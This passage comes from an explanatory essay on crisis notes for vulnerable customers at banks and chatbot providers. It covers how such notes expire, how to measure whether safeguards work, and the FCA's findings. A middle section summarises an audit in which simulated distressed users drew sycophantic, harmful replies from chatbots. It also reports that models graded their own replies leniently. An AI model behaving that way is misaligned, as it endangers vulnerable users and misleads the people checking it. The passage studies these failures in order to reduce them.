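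The study used a single mid-sized assistant, and simulated users may recover more neatly than real ones. Still, its results suggest that a crisis note should contain an instruction as well as a fact. "Ask once how she is before suggesting anything new" would help the chatbot more than "suicidal on 12 November".

A company also has to decide what to do with a note if the customer doesn't answer at review time. She may have recovered, or she may be too low to respond. If the note only gives her something she asked for, the company can extend it once, for three months, then let it lapse and tell her how to restart it. If the note restricts her, for example by delaying her payments, the company should not extend it just because she hasn't answered. She should also be free to keep a note for longer, as people can with a GAMSTOP exclusion, because someone who has had three bad winters may want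 the chatbot to keep a record of them.

### The widow's record

The bank makes its first entry six weeks after the death, when the widow rings about the joint account. It already has the death certificate, so the entry does not need to mention her husband.

| Part of the record | What the bank enters |
|---|---|
| What to do | Ring her before sending any form, and go through it with her. Allow 30 extra days. Help her with the mortgage statement |
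| Where it came from | She asked for this by telephone |
| Who can read it | Her named contact, the bereavement team and the mortgage team |
| What nobody may use it for | Marketing, lending decisions or sharing with other companies |
| When it ends | At a review six months after the death, unless she ends it sooner |
| Who can renew it | Her named contact, after speaking to her and writing a new reason |
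| How she can correct it | Her contact reads it to her, and she can change it in the bank's app |

The chatbot provider keeps a separate record and never shares it with the bank. It keeps a crisis note for two weeks, a period chosen by judgement because no study has tested how long such a note should last. Two weeks covers the day or so that suicidal desire tends to last and allows some time for another peak. If the widow had just left a psychiatric ward, she could ask the provider to keep the note for three months.

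| Time since the death | Bank | Chatbot provider |
|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | Makes the entry above | Keeps nothing after the night of the pension form |
| Week 7 | Learns nothing and changes nothing | Notes: "Said she intended to die by morning and had left letters. Chosen contact alerted. Take care with ambiguous requests." The note will end in two weeks, and the chatbot tells her so the next day |
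| Week 8 | No change | She describes another bad night but no plan. The provider adds this as a new reason and restarts the two weeks |
| Week 10 | No change | Finds no new sign of danger and deletes the note |
| Month 6 | Her contact rings. Letters are fine now, but the mortgage still worries her. The bank deletes everything except the line about the mortgage statement and sets a new review for month 9 | Has no note |
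| Month 9 | She has managed two statements on her own. The bank deletes the last line and tells her that it has | Has no note |

The bank still has the death certificate in the mortgage file. It keeps recordings of her calls for as long as it keeps everyone else's, in an archive that staff don't see when she rings. It also counts her, without her name, among the customers who received bereavement support that year. When she calls about a lost card in the tenth month, a new clerk sees an ordinary account and sends her a replacement card.

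## Testing whether the safeguards help

By the tenth month, the widow's bank has deleted its note and she is an ordinary customer again. But the bank can't tell whether the phone calls helped her, or whether some part of its software still treats her as fragile. It can't answer either question from one customer's case, so the bank and the chatbot provider have to measure what happens to many people, including those their safeguards never reached.

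### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Crises missed | People in crisis whom the safeguard did not reach | They set off no alarm, so nobody is looking at them |
| False alarms | People who got a crisis response they didn't need, and how often | An average hides the few who get one every week |
| Harm avoided | Missed payments, money lost and people who got help, against a comparison group | Most people improve after their worst day anyway |
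| Time under restriction | Hours or days each person spends with a blocked payment or a different model | A short average can hide someone restricted for months |
| Leftover treatment | People the company still treats differently after they have recovered | The record that would identify them may be gone |
| Continued disclosure | How many people in difficulty say so, before and after a change | A fall could mean less distress or less trust |

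Missed crises are the hardest to count. In the earlier example of a million users, the detector caught 1,350 people in crisis and missed 150. Those 150 are among 988,665 unflagged users, so a reviewer who read the conversations of 10,000 of them at random would expect to find one or two. Sampling people who scored just below the threshold is more efficient. If the top 1% of unflagged users included 100 of the 150, a sample of 1,000 from that group would turn up about ten. Reviewers still need some conversations from the other 99%, where they may find people in crisis who showed none of the signs the detector picks up. Since these reviews involve reading private chats, a provider should ask users for permission first.

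The Norwegian gambling trial could measure harm avoided by leaving one group of customers alone for comparison. A chatbot provider shouldn't withhold a crisis response from people who are suicidal, but it can randomly assign them to one of two reasonable responses, such as a helpline number alone or the number plus an offer to help write to a friend.

Deaths are too rare to be the main outcome in most trials. Even among patients who have just left a psychiatric ward, only about 0.28% die by suicide within three months, so a trial would need about 126,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. A provider can instead ask people the next day whether they talked to anyone and whether they feel safer, though those who are worst off may not answer. A bank can measure outcomes more easily by counting missed mortgage payments.

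### Why counting alerts proves little

The number of alerts a provider sends doesn't show whether its safeguards help. If alerts rise from 10,000 in March to 20,000 in April, the provider may have found more people in crisis, which would be the only good explanation. It may instead have lowered its threshold, gained users or started flagging novelists for their fiction.

Counting helpline messages has a similar problem, because it measures what the chatbot did and not what the person did next. Nobody in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues reported calling a helpline. California's annual reports on referrals to crisis services will therefore be useful for showing that operators are following the law, but they won't show that anyone is safer. OpenAI's published tests of its safety summaries also graded the chatbot's replies and not what happened to users afterwards.

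### What British financial firms could show

Banks and insurers have been looking after vulnerable customers for longer, but many of them also measure what staff do rather than what happens to customers. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) reports on a survey of 725 firms and a closer look at how 29 of them monitored results. Most of the 29 could not show that they effectively monitored what happened to vulnerable customers and acted on it. Some had not defined a good result. Others tracked whether staff had followed the procedure for a call, or how long it took to transfer money after a death, which doesn't show whether a widow can understand her mortgage statement.

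In the larger survey, 79% of firms often used complaints in their regular reports, 49% used feedback from vulnerable customers, and only 29% used figures on how many customers took up extra support. More than 85% of firms in retail markets said they had taken significant action to consider vulnerable customers when designing products, but only 29% said they tested how a product affected them. The FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* explains that the survey was voluntary. Firms with little to show may therefore have been less likely to answer. Twenty-nine firms are also too few to give a reliable rate for the whole industry.

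The FCA separately asked seven banks and building societies how they handled bereavement and powers of attorney. At some, call handlers did not check the customer needs already recorded on the system, so some customers went without suitable support. The widow's bank could similarly have a clear note to ring her before sending forms and still send them without ringing. It can test this by sampling customers with such a note and counting how many got a call before the forms arrived.

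Complaints are a poor way to find unfair decisions, because people often don't know why a firm turned them down. In a survey of 1,500 consumers for the FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024), only half of those refused a product said they got an explanation. The lender in the FCA and ICO's example found its unfair rule by checking its own records. The applicants with mobility needs whom it had declined didn't know the rule existed, so they were unlikely to complain about it.

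In the same survey, about four in ten vulnerable customers had told a financial firm about their circumstances, and 58% of those said the firm made changes. The 58% leaves out everyone who kept quiet because they expected a bad response. One man had not told his bank about his gambling addiction because he assumed it would just "stop me from gambling". A bank that surveys only customers with a note on file will miss him. It should instead ask a random sample of all its customers, anonymously, whether they have had difficulties they chose not to mention.

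The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026) shows that firms had still not solved these problems. One firm found that its live chat was confusing customers and agreed to make its messages clearer and train staff. Later evidence showed that the firm was still passing customers from one employee to another. Another firm used a single figure for all its vulnerable customers, which could hide a problem that affected only the bereaved.

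Even one of the FCA's examples of good practice relies partly on measures of activity. After a firm introduced a chat service that looks for signs of vulnerability, its average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its average time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. Both changes would help someone who is anxious about money. But the figures are averages, so they don't show whether the software found the vulnerable customers or whether those customers got the help they needed.

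### An audit with simulated users

Chatbot companies can test replies before any real person is at risk, by having one AI model play a distressed user and another grade the conversation. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, did this with nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the conversation:

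- confirmation of a harmful belief
- permission for a risky action, or help with it
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- an emotional bond with the chatbot
- agreement that nothing is wrong
- praise for suffering or an extreme state of mind

The test used 30 user profiles. One simulated user, for example, was depressed and kept describing suicidal thoughts as ordinary stress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and tried to draw out unsafe replies without asking for anything plainly forbidden. It played each user in three conversations with each chatbot, each up to ten exchanges long, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was in each conversation, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful).

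Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive–compulsive disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions usually did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI.

The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things. Chatbots behaved significantly better with them, so the kind of request alone doesn't explain the poor scores. A chatbot that agrees with a bold business plan may do no harm to most people but encourage someone who is manic and hasn't slept for three days.

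Conversations tended to get worse as they went on. To test whether one message could change this, the researchers took 518 conversations and went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more. In one experiment they rewrote the user's previous message to be calmer, and the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. This shows how closely chatbots follow the user's lead, though a company can't rewrite what its users say. In the other experiment they replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. Over the next five exchanges, its replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the unaltered version, with no clear sign of the benefit fading. That is a small improvement on a ten-point scale, so a safeguard probably has to intervene more than once.

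#### How far the grades can be trusted

To check the automated grades, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the software's and 0.41 with one another's (1 would be a perfect match). The software's ratings therefore matched a doctor's at least as well as a second doctor's did, but the doctors disagreed a good deal about which replies were harmful. Only ten of them gave a specialty, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who had helped design the audit separately scored a third of the conversations, and those scores matched the software's more closely than the doctors' did. Microsoft, which employs one of the researchers, paid for the doctors' ratings. Its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine chatbots.

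Models may also be lenient when grading their own replies. In a separate check, four models scored their own replies 0.9 points lower on average than the other three models did. Opus 4.5, which gave the overall scores, was not one of the nine chatbots tested, so those scores avoid this problem. But Sonnet 4.5 graded the individual exchanges, including its own. When GPT-5 played the users and did the grading instead, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02 in the main audit, although the two figures come from different graders.

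#### What simulation cannot show

Weilnhammer and colleagues' scores are better for comparing chatbots than for estimating how often people come to harm, because a simulated user who sets out to provoke failures will probably see more of them than an ordinary user would. The researchers therefore seem to go too far when they describe their results as a minimum level of risk on the grounds that 30 profiles can't cover the variety of real patients. All nine models also date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers tested them without the memory and extra safeguards of the consumer apps.

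None of the profiles resembles the widow, because the vulnerable users have lasting conditions or traits and the healthy users aren't in crisis. The audit also stops after ten exchanges, so it can't show how a chatbot treats someone who has recovered. Because its users are simulated, it can't measure outcomes such as whether someone slept or rang her sister.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* comes closer, because its simulated users kept talking to the assistant after their crisis. Three reviewers judged whether individual messages fitted a given person, without knowing that some came from the real user's chats. They accepted 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulated messages were believable, but it doesn't show that real people recover in the way the scripts assumed.

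### A test for leftover treatment

A crisis note can expire on time and still leave traces. If the widow missed a payment in the fifth week, her credit score may have fallen, and her chatbot's ordinary memory may still contain "recently widowed" after the note has expired. To find such traces, a company can compare the answers, prices and offers it gives to people whose episode has ended with those it gives to similar people who never had one. Differences that the customer asked for, such as phone calls she wanted to keep, don't count as traces.

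A chatbot provider can test the safeguards with made-up users. It creates pairs of test accounts with the same history, except that one user in each pair goes through a crisis in week 7. The chatbot's note about the crisis expires in week 10. In month 6, both accounts make the same everyday request, such as asking about a holiday or for help with a job application. The tester records whether the chatbot refuses, offers a helpline number without being asked, or brings up the past. The results below are invented.

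| Which account got a refusal, a helpline number or a mention of the past | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 940 |
| Both | 20 |
| Only the account with a past crisis | 32 |
| Only the account without one | 8 |

The accounts with a past crisis got such a response 52 times in 1,000, and the others 28 times. The results differed within 40 pairs, and in 32 of those only the account with a past crisis got the response. Chatbot replies vary, so some pairs will differ by chance. But if the past crisis had no effect, the 40 pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 32 to 8 would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

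The tester can then look for the cause by clearing the ordinary memory and repeating the requests. If the gap disappears, the crisis note did lapse and the trace was in the memory. Memory is a likely source because assistants usually add stored facts about the user to every new conversation, according to *PersistBench* (2026). *PersistBench* also reports that earlier tests of chatbot memory mostly measured recall and overlooked memories that turn up where they don't belong. Yildirim tested something similar by adding a sentence about mental health to the prompt, but a test for traces of a past crisis has to run through the whole episode, including its end, first.

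A bank can make the comparison with real customers, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it receives overdraft applications from 2,000 customers whose bereavement note ended at least three months ago and from 2,000 others of similar age with similar accounts. The bank refuses 9% of the first group and 6% of the second. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 1.4 and 4.6 percentage points.

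Part of that gap may be legitimate, because many widowed people have lost half the household's income and a lender has to consider whether they can repay. So the bank repeats the comparison among customers with similar current incomes. It finds refusal rates of 6.5% and 6%, which means most of the original gap came from income.

If the bank also compared only customers with the same credit score, it could hide the effect it is looking for, because payments missed in the worst weeks may have lowered the score. Those payments really were late, and some lenders will argue that they still predict risk. The bank should publish the gap with and without adjusting for credit score, so that others can see how much of the gap comes from the crisis.

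A gap of half a point also doesn't show that the bank now treats both groups alike. With 2,000 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from 1 point in favour of the bereaved customers to 2 points against them. If the bank decided beforehand to accept a gap of at most 1 point, it would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that the gap was within that limit, assuming the true gap was zero. Few banks have that many recently bereaved overdraft applicants, so several may need to combine their totals.

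### Testing without keeping the record

The lender was able to discover the rule against people with mobility needs because their support needs were still on file. But a bank that deletes its bereavement notes on time can't look up which customers used to have one. If it kept a private list of those customers for fairness checks, it would still be flagging them.

A bank can test its lending software by running pairs of invented applications through a copy of it. The two applications in each pair are identical, except that one includes typical traces of a bereavement, such as a joint account that became a sole one and two late payments in the same month. This test can find unfair rules in the software, but not a clerk's prejudices, and it misses any trace the testers didn't think to include.

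When a real customer's note ends, the bank can ask, "May we check over the next year that we're treating you like anyone else?" A separate team would hold a code for each customer who agrees, without the reason for the note, and delete the code after 12 months. Lending staff would never see it. The people who agree probably trust the bank more than those who refuse, so the bank should also run an anonymous survey that asks people whether someone close to them has died in the past two years and whether the bank has turned them down for anything since. The survey needs no list, though it relies on people's memories.

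The team can also add random errors to its list, using an idea the statistician Stanley Warner proposed for sensitive survey questions in 1965. Suppose the list has equal numbers of customers with and without a past note, and a computer switches a random quarter of the labels before anyone sees them. A real gap of 3 points between the groups then appears as 1.5 points, because each group now contains some of the other's members. The team doubles the result to correct for this. Nobody who reads the list can be sure about any one customer, but the bank needs about four times as many people for an equally precise answer.

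Blurring the labels gives weak protection for anything more sensitive than a bereavement, since each label is still right three times out of four. When testing whether traces of a suicidal episode remain, a chatbot provider should use only made-up accounts. Even a coded list of people who were once suicidal could end up in a lawsuit or a bankruptcy sale as easily as their conversations.
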